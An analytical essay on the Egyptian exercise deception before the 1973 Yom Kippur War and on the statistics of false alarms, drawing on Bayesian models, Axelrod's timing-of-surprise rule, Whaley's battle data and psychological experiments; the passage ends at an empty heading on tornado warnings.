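On 4 October Egypt announced that it was releasing many of the reservists and that the rest would go home when the exercise ended. According to the anonymously written website yom-kippur-1973.info, the Egyptian press gave the number released as 20,000. If both figures are right, Egypt released about one reservist in seven. The releases made the army look as if it was standing down, but they made little difference to the crossing because the assault depended on regular troops. Five infantry divisions of regulars already held positions along the canal.

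Egypt also gave signs of routine that took little effort. It announced that soldiers could apply to go on pilgrimage to Mecca, and units drew up lists of names over open radio channels so that Israel would hear. Segal and colleagues, relying on Heikal, describe two small items that Sadat had the Cairo newspaper *Al-Ahram* print because Israelis read it closely, one about the pilgrimage lists for officers and the other about talks the defence minister would hold with a foreign counterpart on 8 October. Military courses continued, and the government did not evacuate civilians near the front until after the fighting started. On the morning of 6 October, Israeli lookouts could still see Egyptian soldiers without helmets, swimming and fishing in the canal.

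Most of these soldiers believed they were on an exercise. Egyptian brigade and battalion commanders learned about the war only on 5 October, and several ministers, including the foreign minister, were abroad when it began. Any Israeli agent or radio operator who listened to ordinary Egyptian officers heard men who meant what they said. The late notice left commanders very little time to prepare their units, but the years of rehearsal must have made that easier to accept.

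### What the exercise left unexplained

The Egyptian exercise did not explain Syria's build-up. The Syrian army kept regular troops within a few kilometres of the Israeli line on the Golan Heights, so it could move from defence to attack with little visible preparation. By the end of September it had completed most of that preparation. Israeli intelligence read the deployment as defensive or as preparation for a limited strike, rather than as training. A recent air battle supported both readings. On 13 September Israeli pilots had shot down twelve Syrian fighters for the loss of one aircraft, which gave Syria reason to fear another attack or to want revenge.

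Under the Concept, Syria would fight only alongside Egypt, so if Egypt was just on exercise, the Syrian divisions could not be about to start a war. An Egyptian announcement of an exercise therefore made Syrian preparations look harmless too, although it did not mention them.

Israel also received direct warnings. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to a meeting near Tel Aviv and told the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that Egypt and Syria were planning a joint attack. Foreign intelligence sources had already given Israel eleven warnings of war that month.

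On the night of 4 October the Soviet Union sent aircraft to Egypt and Syria to bring home the families of its remaining advisers. The families had not left before earlier manoeuvres, and an exercise would not have endangered them, so Moscow evidently expected or at least feared fighting. The American ambassador, Kenneth Keating, later told Meir that his government had asked Israel about the unscheduled Soviet flights. Israel answered that it knew of them but was not sure of their purpose. It also confirmed that Syrian Sukhoi bombers had moved to an airfield north of Damascus, but could not explain why.

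Israel's regular forces began preparing for war on 5 October. That morning military intelligence sent out a review titled "Alert Status and Activity in Syria and Egypt as of 051000 Oct. 73". It listed many indicators that, taken together, should have suggested to an experienced reader that both armies had finished preparing and were about to attack. Military intelligence still rated an Egyptian attack improbable. It reasoned that Egypt could not have changed its mind about the balance of forces, so the assault positions on the canal must mean something else. Zeira's staff continued to attribute the Egyptian movements to the exercise.

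Five of the research division's six senior analysts on Syria and Egypt disagreed with the review's conclusion and thought war certain or highly likely. None of the ministers and generals who depended on the division learned this. The exercise cover had therefore largely failed to deceive the specialists on Egypt and Syria, but the officers above them kept explaining the evidence as an exercise.

6 October was Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Early that day, a source of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, convinced the government that war was about to start. Israeli leaders expected the attack at about six in the evening, but it came at two in the afternoon. Tovy estimates that the army had about ten hours' notice. Most of its reservists had not reached their units when Egyptian infantry began to cross the Suez Canal.

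### The American estimates

American agencies at first assessed the threat better than Israel's did. In May 1973 the CIA issued a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' formal joint judgement, on the danger of war between Egypt and Israel. It found Sadat's threats consistent both with preparing to fight and with trying to force diplomacy. It warned that if diplomacy failed, he might find the temptation to use force irresistible, and that he could talk himself into a crisis in which doing nothing looked more dangerous than attacking. It added that any Egyptian attack would come despite the likely military result.

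The September reports were more specific. In the middle of the month, about three weeks before the attack, the CIA had a report from a human source that described the Syrian movements on the Golan as preparations for war disguised as training. It said senior Egyptian and Syrian officers had planned a joint operation in which forces would move "under the guise of training". A report of 29 September described a Syrian plan for at least four divisions to attack on an 80-kilometre front, for which brigade commanders already had their orders.

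On 4 October the agencies still considered major hostilities unlikely "for the immediate future". Segal and colleagues cite a CIA document of 5 October noting that Egypt's exercises and alerts were on a much larger scale than before, but this did not change the estimate. A paper published on the day of the attack stated that neither side seemed bent on war. The official post-mortem of December 1973, declassified in 2009, called the intelligence "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate" and the conclusions "starkly" wrong.

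The reasons the Americans misjudged it are disputed. The CIA says in its summary of the released documents that analysts did not explore the possibility that leaders might go to war for political ends at the risk of losing, but the estimate of May 1973 comes close to describing that possibility. In *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur 'intelligence failure'*, Rezk (2017) concludes from British and American documents that analysts in both countries understood Sadat's intentions well but did not take them seriously, because they wrongly thought Egypt's army was in too poor a state to attempt a crossing. The spring warnings fit Rezk's account better than the CIA's.

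Israel's confidence reinforced the mistake. Keating told Meir that when Washington asked about the Egyptian and Syrian deployments, Israeli officers conceded that they looked threatening but judged them defensive. The two services seemed to agree, largely because the Americans were repeating the Israeli assessment. Ray Cline, who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau, said during the war that "we were brainwashed by the Israelis, who brainwashed themselves." Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, later partly blamed Sadat, who he said had "overwhelmed us with information and let us draw the wrong conclusion."

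### Deception, dogma, or a few men?

Egyptian writers give the deception most of the credit. Mansour (2023), in *Strategic deception in the October War*, treats it as evidence of Egypt's genius for planning. Tovy's account is more sober, but he too thinks the deception prevented the warning Israel needed. But much of the Egyptian evidence comes from memoirs by generals and politicians who had reason to be proud of the plan. Sheffy, in *Overcoming Strategic Weakness*, notes that no Egyptian archives are open and that historians' verdicts on the deception range from "great skill" to "rather primitive". Without the archives, nobody can say with confidence which harmless-looking activities were part of the plan and which were routine.

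Another group of historians blames the Concept, the Israeli officers' settled belief that Egypt would not attack. These historians argue that the officers fitted the evidence to that belief. The exercise was a convenient explanation, but without it they would have found another. Grabo explains the American surprise in Korea in much the same way.

The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure for the Israeli government, severely criticised the Concept. Some later writing has focused on individuals, above all Zeira, and accuses him of manipulating information. His handling of the research division's estimates supports at least part of that charge. He was entitled to tell the government that he believed in the Concept, but he should also have told it that most of his specialists disagreed.

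The remaining argument is about Ashraf Marwan, a spy for the Mossad who worked in Sadat's office and was the son-in-law of Sadat's predecessor, Gamal Abdel Nasser. By most accounts, his documents were a main basis for the Concept. Marwan also gave the warning on the eve of the war, and the Mossad published documents about it in 2023. According to Middle East Eye's *Israel: Mossad reveals its Egyptian spy warned of Yom Kippur war 'tomorrow'*, he told the head of the Mossad that the chance of war the next day was 99 per cent.

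In retirement Zeira claimed that Marwan had been a double agent. Brookings' *How Israel ignored its most valuable spy* treats this as an attempt to clear military intelligence of blame. *A Question of Loyalty*, a journal article, examines the case against Marwan, finds it groundless and calls him the best source the Mossad ever had. In September 2025 the Israeli newspaper *Yedioth Ahronoth* reopened the question with an investigation that called him "the spearhead of the Egyptian deception" (quoted in Egypt Today's *Israeli media says Ashraf Marwan was ‘spearhead of Egyptian deception’*, 2025). Ynetnews' *Egypt praises 1973 Yom Kippur war spy after Israeli report* adds that the investigation drew on previously unpublished intelligence files and found that he had passed false alerts to Israel before the war. A writer for the Israeli organisation ICGS also thinks the evidence, on balance, favours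 the double-agent theory.

Marwan's false alerts conditioned Israel whether or not Egypt directed him. If it did, they were deliberate and aimed at the Mossad, while the exercises conditioned the observers along the canal. If he was honest and Sadat postponed the war in the spring, the alerts had the same effect by accident. Either way, Israel had acted on reports of war earlier in 1973 and come to regret it. His warning on the last night that war was 99 per cent certain is harder to fit into a deception, because it deprived Egypt of several hours of surprise. Supporters of the theory that Egypt directed him have to argue that it let him reveal the date to protect his credibility, once it was too late for Israel to use it.

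Comparing the spring and autumn of 1973 allows a rough test of these explanations. In both May and October the Concept was the same, and Zeira held the same post and gave the same advice. Yet Dayan and Elazar prepared for war against that advice in the spring and waited in the autumn. By autumn, the spring alert had raised Zeira's standing. Egypt had also given Israel a familiar explanation, with dates, for the activity it saw, after months of reports about a weak and divided enemy. The comparison is imperfect because the spring reports had named an approximate date and most of the September reports had not. Still, it suggests that the Concept alone cannot explain October. Repetition mattered, though the costly spring alert probably mattered more than the manoeuvres.

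### If there had been no exercises

Even if Egypt had held no manoeuvres since 1968 and had announced none in October 1973, Zeira could still have called its deployment defensive, as Israeli officers did to the Americans. He dismissed the Syrian army, which was also in attack positions, without needing an exercise to explain it.

Without the announced Egyptian exercise, Dayan and Elazar might have behaved differently. In the days before the war, they reinforced the Golan Heights, where nobody was explaining the Syrian buildup as training. The army laid new minefields, improved its anti-tank obstacles, sent up another armoured brigade and decided to mobilize one more. On the canal, where Egypt had far more troops, it did much less until 5 October. Geography explains part of the difference, because Israeli villages lay close to the Syrian line while the empty Sinai lay behind the canal. Still,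 the two fronts shared a Concept and a high command, and the one with an announced exercise got less attention. The exercise's closing date probably also made it easier to wait. If the exercise was due to end on 7 October, a minister who hesitated to disrupt the country over the holiday could tell himself that he would know Egypt's intentions within days.

Earlier mobilization might not have saved the canal line. *The Yom Kippur War* (BESA Center, 2020), by the retired Israeli general Gershon Hacohen, argues that two or three more days would have helped against Syria but probably not against Egypt. Israel's tanks lacked artillery support and met infantry with anti-tank missiles, and Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles kept the air force from supporting them. Israel's counterattacks of 8 and 9 October failed even though reserve divisions had arrived by then. In April 1973 the air force's commander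 had promised, with little regard for those missiles, to hold off any Egyptian beachhead for 24 hours. Hacohen thinks that blaming everything on the missing warning suited the generals because it drew attention away from their plans. Three years before Hamas attacked from Gaza, he warned that a failure on this scale could happen again.

His argument does not account for the afternoon of 6 October, when the Egyptians were crossing the water and most exposed. By the 8th they were dug in. Tovy stresses that the Israeli tanks could not reach their prepared positions along the canal in time to fire on the crossing. Tanks already there would have met the first wave before it could set up its defences, though under fire from Egyptian guns and tanks on the western bank. Nobody can know how that fight would have ended, but if the exercises affected the fighting, they most likely did so in those first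 hours.

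## Why a run of harmless exercises is weak evidence

Israeli officers had watched several years of Egyptian manoeuvres end peacefully, and they were right to give that record some weight. How much weight it deserved depends on how a government planning an attack would have timed it, which observers seldom spell out.

### Twenty harmless exercises

Suppose a neighbour schedules 21 exercises near a defender's border. Before they begin, the defender thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the neighbour plans to use one of them as cover for an attack. Assume that a peaceful neighbour never attacks. If the first 20 exercises pass without incident, how likely is an attack at the twenty-first?

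Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, shows how much a run of harmless exercises should change the defender's estimate. *Bayes Theorem for Analysis*, an article from the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, treats strategic warning as a natural use for the rule, because the analyst is weighing the odds of an imminent attack against the odds of none. The rule is simplest when written in odds. The defender starts with odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25, that his neighbour is a planner. He multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if the neighbour is a planner divided by its probability if the neighbour is peaceful. A peaceful neighbour's twenty exercises are certain to be harmless, so the ratio equals the probability that a planner would have let all twenty pass without attacking.

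Suppose the planner is an opportunist who has a 10 per cent chance of attacking at any given exercise. The chance that he lets twenty pass is 0.9^20, or 0.122. The odds that the neighbour is a planner therefore fall from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.122 = 0.030, a probability of 2.9 per cent. The risk of attack at the next exercise is a tenth of that, about 0.3 per cent. It was 2 per cent at the first exercise, so the defender has good reason to relax.

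A planner may instead have secretly chosen one of the 21 exercises for the attack, each equally likely. The chance that such a planner would let the first twenty pass is one in 21, so the odds that the neighbour is planning an attack fall to 0.25 ÷ 21 = 0.012, or a probability of about 1.2 per cent. But a planner who has waited this long must attack at the twenty-first exercise, so the risk that day is also 1.2 per cent. At the first exercise it was 20 per cent divided by 21, or just under 1 per cent. Twenty quiet exercises have cut the probability that the neighbour is planning an attack from 20 per cent to 1.2 per cent, yet the risk of an attack at the next exercise is slightly higher than it was at the first.

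Finally, suppose that any neighbour planning an attack would have intended from the beginning to launch it during the twenty-first exercise. The first twenty would then be harmless whether or not the neighbour was planning an attack, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the risk is still 20 per cent.

| How a planner picks his moment | Chance that he lets 20 exercises pass | Chance that the neighbour is a planner after 20 | Risk at the 21st |
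|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks at each exercise with a 10% chance | 12.2% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| Has one secret date, equally likely to be any of the 21 | 4.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Always meant to strike at the 21st | 100% | 20% | 20% |

Every row has the same record of harmless exercises, but the risk differs by a factor of almost seventy. An adversary who decides when to attack also decides which exercises will be harmless, so he chooses the defender's sample. A buyer can learn a good deal about a barrel of apples by tasting twenty drawn at random, but if the seller picks them, he learns mostly what the seller wanted him to taste.

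The last two rows may describe the same planner, who has picked a date for the attack. They differ in whether the defender has any reason to single out this exercise. A defender who knows only that a date exists should put the chance of attack at 1.2 per cent. If something marks the twenty-first exercise as the one a planner would have waited for, the chance rises towards 20 per cent.

Even a little of that suspicion matters. Suppose the defender thinks that one planner in ten would have waited for exactly this exercise and that the other nine are opportunists. After twenty harmless exercises, most of the opportunists would already have attacked, but the patient planner would still be waiting. The risk of attack is then 2.6 per cent, about nine times the figure for opportunists alone, and nearly all of it comes from the patient planner.

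### What it costs to react

Whether a 1.2 per cent risk justifies mobilizing depends on how the loss from mobilizing compares with the loss from a surprise attack. Suppose mobilizing causes a loss of 1 unit, being surprised causes a loss of 50, and mobilizing prevents the whole loss from an attack. Mobilizing is then worthwhile when the risk is above 1 in 50, or 2 per cent. For a defender who faces an opportunist, the risk starts at exactly 2 per cent and falls below it after the first quiet exercise. Against the planner with a secret date, the risk stays between 1.0 and 1.2 per cent, so the defender should not mobilize at any of the 21 exercises.

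Comparing total costs gives the same result. Mobilizing at all 21 exercises costs 21. Never mobilizing costs, on average, 20 per cent of 50, which is 10 (or 8.9 against the opportunist, who might not attack during any of the 21). The loss from surprise would have to exceed 105 for mobilizing every time to be the better policy. So a defender can reason correctly, decline to mobilize at every exercise, and still have one chance in five of being surprised and, in hindsight, judged complacent.

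This also lets the attacker exploit his control over the number of exercises, even against a defender whose attention never fades. If the planner with a secret date holds only nine, the risk at each is above 2 per cent and the defender should mobilize every time, but if he holds thirteen, it never reaches 2 per cent and the defender should never mobilize. The chance of war is 20 per cent in both cases. The four added exercises, which his army may need for training anyway, make the risk at each one too low to justify the expense of mobilizing.

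Defenders can respond with cheaper measures. Suppose that cancelling leave and moving one brigade forward costs 0.2 and would halve the loss from an attack. These steps are worth taking whenever the risk of attack is above 0.8 per cent. If the attack date is secret, that includes all 21 exercises, for a total cost of 4.2 against an expected saving of 5. The advantage disappears if the measures prevent less than 42 per cent of the loss.

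### One more indicator

The defender also has evidence besides the number of past exercises. Suppose he learns that foreign advisers are flying their families home, as Soviet advisers did in October 1973, and suppose this would happen before 80 per cent of attacks and during 5 per cent of ordinary exercises. These invented percentages give a likelihood ratio of 16. If he faces the planner with a secret date, the odds of attack rise from 0.012 to 0.19, and the risk from 1.2 to 16 per cent. If he faces the opportunist, the risk rises from 0.3 to 4.5 per cent. In both cases the defender should now mobilize, despite the twenty harmless exercises.

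Much weaker evidence would be enough to cross the 2 per cent line. If the defender faces an opportunist, he needs an indicator about seven times as likely before an attack as during an exercise. If he faces an attacker who has secretly set a date, a ratio of less than two is enough. Tanks moving to the border don't meet even the lower threshold. If they move before 95 per cent of attacks and during 90 per cent of exercises, the ratio is 1.06 and the risk barely changes. Exercise cover pushes the likelihood ratio of the most visible indicators down towards 1. It cannot do this for indicators that have no place in an exercise, so the attacker has to keep those secret.

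The absence of an indicator is also evidence. If the families stay, the risk from a secret date falls from 1.2 to about 0.25 per cent. But an attacker who knows which signs the defender is looking for will try to suppress them, and then their absence is as weak as evidence as the quiet exercises are.

### Axelrod's model of when to spend a surprise

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the American political scientist Robert Axelrod gave a general explanation of why a planner might pass up twenty chances to attack and take the next. He considered any resource that lets one state surprise another, such as a double agent, a broken code, a new weapon, or a sudden departure from standard operating procedure. Using such a resource risks revealing it, so its owner must decide whether to use it now or save it for a more important occasion.

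A routine of harmless exercises fits this description, because it teaches the neighbour to tolerate them, and the attacker can probably exploit that tolerance only once.

Axelrod assumes that the stakes vary from one occasion to the next and that the owner of the resource does not control them. The owner knows the current stakes and how often large and small stakes turn up, but not when the next large one will come. He wants the highest average gain and does not mind risk. Under these assumptions, his best policy is to ignore every occasion when the stakes are below a certain threshold and use the resource on the first one that reaches it.

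Axelrod illustrates this with a dice game. His figures fit a game in which the player rolls one die, then either collects twice the number in dollars and stops, or pays the number in dollars and rolls again. A player who always stops after the first roll wins $7 on average. Waiting for a three or better raises the average to $8.25, the best possible. Waiting for a six loses $3 on average, because the player pays for too many low rolls first. Waiting helps only up to a point, which depends on how much it costs.

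A later adaptation, by Axelrod and Iliev, in *The Timing of Cyber Conflict*, sets the rule out more fully. They wrote it for software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can exploit until the victim repairs them, but the structure is the same. *Persistence*, P, is the chance that the resource will still work next year if its owner leaves it alone. *Stealth*, S, is the chance that it will still work if he uses it. With a discount factor w for gains that come later, a threshold T, and an average gain G(T) on the occasions when he acts, the value of the resource is

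V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) ÷ [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w × (P − S)]

where s is the stake on a given occasion and Pr(s ≥ T) is how often it reaches the threshold. The owner picks the T that makes V largest.

Axelrod and Iliev consider a case where the stakes are equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6, w is 0.9 and use halves the resource's chance of survival. If Persistence is only 0.1, the owner should act at once whatever the stakes, since the resource will soon be gone. If it is 1.0, he should wait until the stakes are at least 4. Greater Stealth lowers this threshold, because a resource that is likely to survive use need not be saved. More lopsided stakes raise it. They argue that in international affairs the most important events are far more important than typical ones, and they represent this with stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

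The cover that exercises provide has high Persistence, since another peaceful season leaves it intact, and very low Stealth, since manoeuvres the year after an invasion will alarm the neighbours. With P at 1, S at 0 and the lopsided stakes, the formula gives a threshold of 32, so the owner does best to strike only when the stakes are largest. That policy is worth 21.3, about twice the 10.5 from striking at the first opportunity.

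At every stake of 16 or less, then, this planner behaves exactly as a peaceful neighbour would. Each of those occasions has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a defender learns nothing from them, however many there are, about what will happen at 32. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that it would be a mistake for defenders to judge their own vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low or moderate. According to the abstract of the 1979 article, leaders may also be overconfident in their predictions of an opponent just when the stakes get large.

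Before counting a past exercise as reassurance, a defender should ask what the neighbour would have gained by attacking then. The American analysts who believed the Soviet announcements in the summer of 1968 had seen years of honest ones, but in most of those years Moscow had no rebellious ally to invade. The defender can learn much only from exercises held when an attack would have been about as tempting as it is now, and there may be two or three of them, or none. If there were several and the neighbour didn't attack during any of them, that is real evidence of peaceful intent.

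The stakes also depend on whether the means of deception suits the occasion. Axelrod notes that a deception about tank operations is of little use in what is mainly an air battle. Egypt's habit of rehearsing canal crossings became much more useful once Sadat had settled on a limited crossing, though the exercises themselves did not need to change.

Axelrod adds two refinements in footnotes. First, if a resource loses value over time rather than with each event, its owner has more reason to use it during a long peace, when important events are years apart, and may then use it for smaller things such as distorting the other side's defence plans. Second, governments can sometimes prevent high-stakes moments from arising. Treaties that withdraw troops in stages can keep the stakes about equal at each step, so that cheating never suddenly becomes worthwhile for either side.

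### When the baseline moves

All of this assumes the exercises are alike. In practice they can grow, and a defender who compares each one with the one before may miss the growth.

If activity near a border rises by 5 per cent a month, but weather and training calendars commonly make it swing by 20 per cent from one month to the next, no monthly report will contain anything remarkable. Yet activity will be 80 per cent higher after one year, more than triple its original level after two, and nearly six times that level after three. An analyst used to the current level will be truthful in reporting that the month was normal.

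Comparing activity with a longer period helps to detect fast growth. If activity grows by 5 per cent a month, it stays about 35 per cent above the average of the previous twelve months, which ought to attract attention. At 1 per cent a month it is only 7 per cent above that average, which would pass for noise, but the growth adds up to 80 per cent in five years. Someone who increases activity slowly enough can avoid standing out against any moving average. Comparing with a fixed year solves this problem, but armies change for ordinary reasons, so an old baseline will produce many false alarms.

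It is better still to estimate how long the neighbour would need to prepare an attack. Suppose its army needs ten days to go from its usual posture to an attack, and each monthly exercise leaves behind enough fuel, bridging or road-building to shorten this by six hours. The defender needs 48 hours to bring up reservists. After 32 months the neighbour also needs 48 hours, and after the thirty-third exercise it can attack before the defender is ready. That exercise is no larger than the others, so an analyst who looks only for changes in activity would miss the danger. Counting convoys in and out is not enough to make this estimate, as Egypt's deliveries of bridging equipment showed.

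Growth of this sort weakens the earlier record in a second way. The first twenty exercises were harmless partly because an attack from those positions would have failed or given the defender ample warning, and the twenty-first starts from different positions.

Axelrod concluded that the potential for surprise and deception may increase as observational technology improves. For exercises, one plausible reason is that an intelligence service that watches depots by satellite builds a longer and more detailed record of normal behaviour, and trusts it more.

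### Where the models fail

The figures above depend on a prior probability that nobody can measure. With a secret date and 21 exercises, the defender should mobilize at the last one only if his initial suspicion was above 30 per cent. Two competent analysts could easily start on opposite sides of that threshold. The CIA did make a serious attempt to apply the method. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an account of that work, describes many limitations and calls the results on the Middle East less satisfying and less impressive than those of the other two studies. The Middle East was also the hardest of the three problems, and so the one where help would have been most useful.

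The assumption that a neighbour's intentions, hostile or peaceful, are fixed from the outset does not fit the main cases. The Soviet Politburo was still deciding whether to invade Czechoslovakia during the Neman exercise. If a peaceful government has even a half a per cent chance of turning hostile and attacking at each new exercise, no record of harmless exercises, however long, can bring the risk at the next one below half a per cent.

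Axelrod's threshold rule assumes that the stakes come from outside, whereas governments often create the crisis in which they then act. Axelrod proved the rule optimal for his own model, but he also showed that it need not be optimal in a broader class of models, where the present situation influences the next. Axelrod and Iliev leave open how a decision-maker would estimate the quantities in the formula, and they say that it does not capture two sides reacting to each other. Governments also depart from the rule. Axelrod and Iliev think China did so in 2010, when it halted rare-earth exports to Japan in a dispute over a detained trawler captain. China got the captain back, but importers began investing in production elsewhere, and China had used up leverage it could have saved for a more important dispute.

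The most important omission from the cost-loss calculation is probably how the two sides react to mobilization. The calculation assumes that the defender's mobilization has no effect on the attacker's plans, but it may deter him. The exercise then ends harmlessly because the defender responded, as may have happened after Israel's alert in the spring of 1973. A defender who counts such an episode as a false alarm mistakes evidence of danger for evidence of safety. The calculation also assigns every mobilization the same cost, although the next one may be harder to order after several that no attack followed.

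## What the historical record and experiments show about false alarms

Israel's leaders were probably slower to act in October 1973 because their alert in May had cost so much. Military writers often treat it as a general rule that false alarms make surprise more likely, and support it with lists of famous cases. These lists leave out defenders who had false alarms and were ready anyway, and defenders who were surprised without an earlier false alarm. A fair test needs a set of attacks that includes these cases too.

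### Whaley's battles

In *Stratagem* (1969), Whaley collected more than a hundred battles and operations from 1914 to 1968, ending with the invasion of Czechoslovakia. For each, he compared the attacker's plans with the defender's expectations and recorded the warnings, the leaks and the result. *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore* (1980), a study for the CIA's Office of Research and Development, used a larger set of his data to test common beliefs about deception, including that false alarms help the attacker. For 224 cases, the data had usable entries on both whether the defender had earlier false alerts and whether the attack surprised him.

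| Attacks that achieved surprise | After earlier false alerts | Without earlier false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker used deception | 23 of 23 (100%) | 106 of 115 (92%) |
| Attacker did not use deception | 1 of 3 (33%) | 26 of 83 (31%) |
| All attacks | 24 of 26 (92%) | 132 of 198 (67%) |

The bottom row seems to settle whether false alerts make surprise more likely. Surprise followed in 92 per cent of cases with false alerts and 67 per cent of cases without them. If false alerts made no difference, a gap this wide would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times.

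But attackers also used deception in 23 of the 26 attacks that followed false alerts, or 88 per cent, compared with 58 per cent of the rest. Deception was much more closely associated with surprise than false alerts were. Attackers who used it achieved surprise in 129 of 138 cases, and those who did not in 27 of 86. Even if the false alerts had no effect, about 22 of the 26 attacks, or 85 per cent, would have been expected to achieve surprise at the rates in the right-hand column. Deception accounts for nearly three-quarters of the gap, and the remainder amounts to fewer than two battles.

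The remainder could easily be luck. Nine attacks that used deception failed to surprise anyone, all of them among the 115 without false alerts. If those nine failures were spread at random among the 138 attacks with deception, there would be about an 18 per cent chance that none was among the 23 with false alerts. For that chance to fall below 5 per cent, more than forty attacks with false alerts, instead of 23, would have had to achieve surprise without a failure. The row without deception has only three attacks that followed false alerts, too few to help.

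False alerts may still help an attacker. An attacker who already succeeds 92 per cent of the time can gain at most eight percentage points from them, and 23 battles are too few to detect an improvement of that size.

### How the cases got into the data

The 1980 study includes a caution about its sampling, and Whaley's description of his method gives more reason for care. Only six of the cases in *Stratagem* were already labelled as deception when he found them. About halfway through the research, he adopted a rule of thumb of looking closely for deception wherever a source reported surprise. He also treated lopsided casualties and unexpectedly good results as clues. This is a sensible way to find hidden deceptions, but it means he searched hardest in battles where surprise had succeeded and was more likely to miss deceptions that fooled nobody.

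This habit probably exaggerates the link between deception and surprise, and it may hide an effect of false alerts. Suppose that 20 of the 57 attacks with no false alert, no recorded deception and no surprise included a deception that failed. The rate of surprise for deception without false alerts would then fall from 92 to 79 per cent, so false alerts could matter more. But a historian who knows that a defender was surprised has a reason to look for earlier false alarms, which would inflate the 24 out of 26. Nobody can tell from the table which bias is larger.

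The cases are not all independent either. *Stratagem* treats the German attacks on the Netherlands, Belgium and France on 10 May 1940 as three cases. If the 1980 study did the same, Hitler's postponements of a single offensive could account for the false alerts in three of its 26 cases.

Most of Whaley's cases are also attacks that took place. *Stratagem* includes Germany's 1940 plan to invade Britain, which Hitler never carried out, but a government that quietly dropped its plan to attack after seeing its neighbour mobilize usually left no battle to record. The table therefore shows how often attackers achieved surprise, but not how often an alert prevented a war.

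The study also found that attackers seldom planned the false alerts. Most presumably came from postponed operations, mistaken reports or nervousness. So the 26 cases are poor evidence about deliberate conditioning of the kind Egypt is supposed to have practised on the canal.

### An error in an army manual

The US Army's *FM 90-2*, a 1988 manual on battlefield deception, misreports the study's result. It gives 92 per cent as the rate of surprise when attackers combined false alerts with other deception, and 67 per cent as the rate when they used deception without false alerts. Both figures come from the bottom row of the table, which combines attacks with and without deception. The correct figure for deception without false alerts is 106 of 115, or 92 per cent. The manual's figures imply that adding false alerts to a deception plan raises the chance of surprise by 25 points. In the data the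 difference is eight points, which may be due to chance.

The manual cites a 1981 edition of the study, but the mistake does not depend on the edition. Two sentences later, the manual reports that surprise followed in all 23 cases with both false alarms and attempted deception, which cannot be true if the rate for that combination was 92 per cent.

The manual also calls false alerts a "method of desensitizing an enemy", although the study had found few that were planned. Its example of British raids on Germany instead shows a defender reacting predictably, which is as useful to an attacker as a defender ignoring warnings. For some time, fast British Mosquito bombers had flown the same route to bomb Berlin. On 17 August 1943, eight of them flew it again and drew 203 German fighters to the city, while 597 bombers set out for Peenemünde, the rocket research site on the Baltic coast. The German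 air defence reacted strongly in the wrong place because the earlier Mosquito raids had been real, not false alarms.

The manual also describes a case where repetition failed. Soviet forces on the Eastern Front attempted radio deception about every two weeks, and the Germans generally exposed it by checking the signals against air reconnaissance and agents' reports. Careless repetition gave the Germans more chances to learn to recognize the trick.

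Another result in the manual may be more useful for understanding 1973. In 110 of 131 historical deceptions, the deceiver exploited something the victim already believed, and surprise was more likely when he did. The coding problems affect this result too, since a historian can usually find some earlier belief that made a surprise possible. Still, the result fits 1973, when the exercises supported a theory that Israeli officers already held.

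### Cancelled shocks and unreliable alarms

Experimenters, unlike historians, can give false alarms to some people and not to others. The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz warned volunteers of an electric shock, cancelled the threat, and then threatened them again. He called the loss of credibility that follows a cancelled warning the false alarm effect. His book *Cry Wolf* (1984) describes a series of these experiments. The first used a bare threat, and later ones varied the pacing of the warnings and the probability of the shock, gave volunteers a way to protect themselves, and put them under time pressure.

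In the versions where volunteers could protect themselves, the warning had three stages, and they had three minutes to act before the shock. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first stage began. In a later experiment, Breznitz used instructions to change when volunteers had to decide, so that he could separate the effect of false alarms on fear from their effect on protective action. He judged the effects in the series relatively strong and reliable.

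The experiments are good evidence that a cancelled threat can weaken the response to the next one, but a poor guide to how much it would weaken a government's response. In the experiments, the same volunteer felt the fear, made the decision and took the shock. In a government, one person reads the reports, another decides whether to mobilize, and the public suffers most of the harm. The volunteers' early decisions may still be relevant, because an attacker who announces an exercise usually gives that explanation early in the buildup.

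Researchers have also studied how people respond to alarms that are often false. In one experiment, 138 students worked on computer tasks while alarms of low, medium or high urgency sounded, and 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the alarms were true. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true.

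Matching is a bad policy, even though it feels reasonable. If a quarter of alarms are true and the student cannot tell which, answering a quarter of them means missing three-quarters of the real ones. He will be right 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if he ignored every alarm. If he answered every alarm, he would miss no real ones. Whichever kind of error is worse, one of those two policies does at least as well as matching. Under the assumptions made earlier, a defender should mobilize whenever the risk is above 2 per cent, so he should respond to every alarm if one in four is true.

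People with better information respond differently to false alarms. Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined radar records of almost 500 alerts that warned American controllers of a possible collision, and found that nearly half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored true ones or responded to them more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They could see the aircraft on their screens, so they did not need to judge an alert by how often earlier ones had been false.

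People miss more targets when targets are rare, even when no alarm is involved. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything stop looking sooner. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) ran a similar search but let volunteers correct their last answer, and the extra misses largely disappeared, which suggests that many of those misses were hasty responses.

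### Tornado warnings

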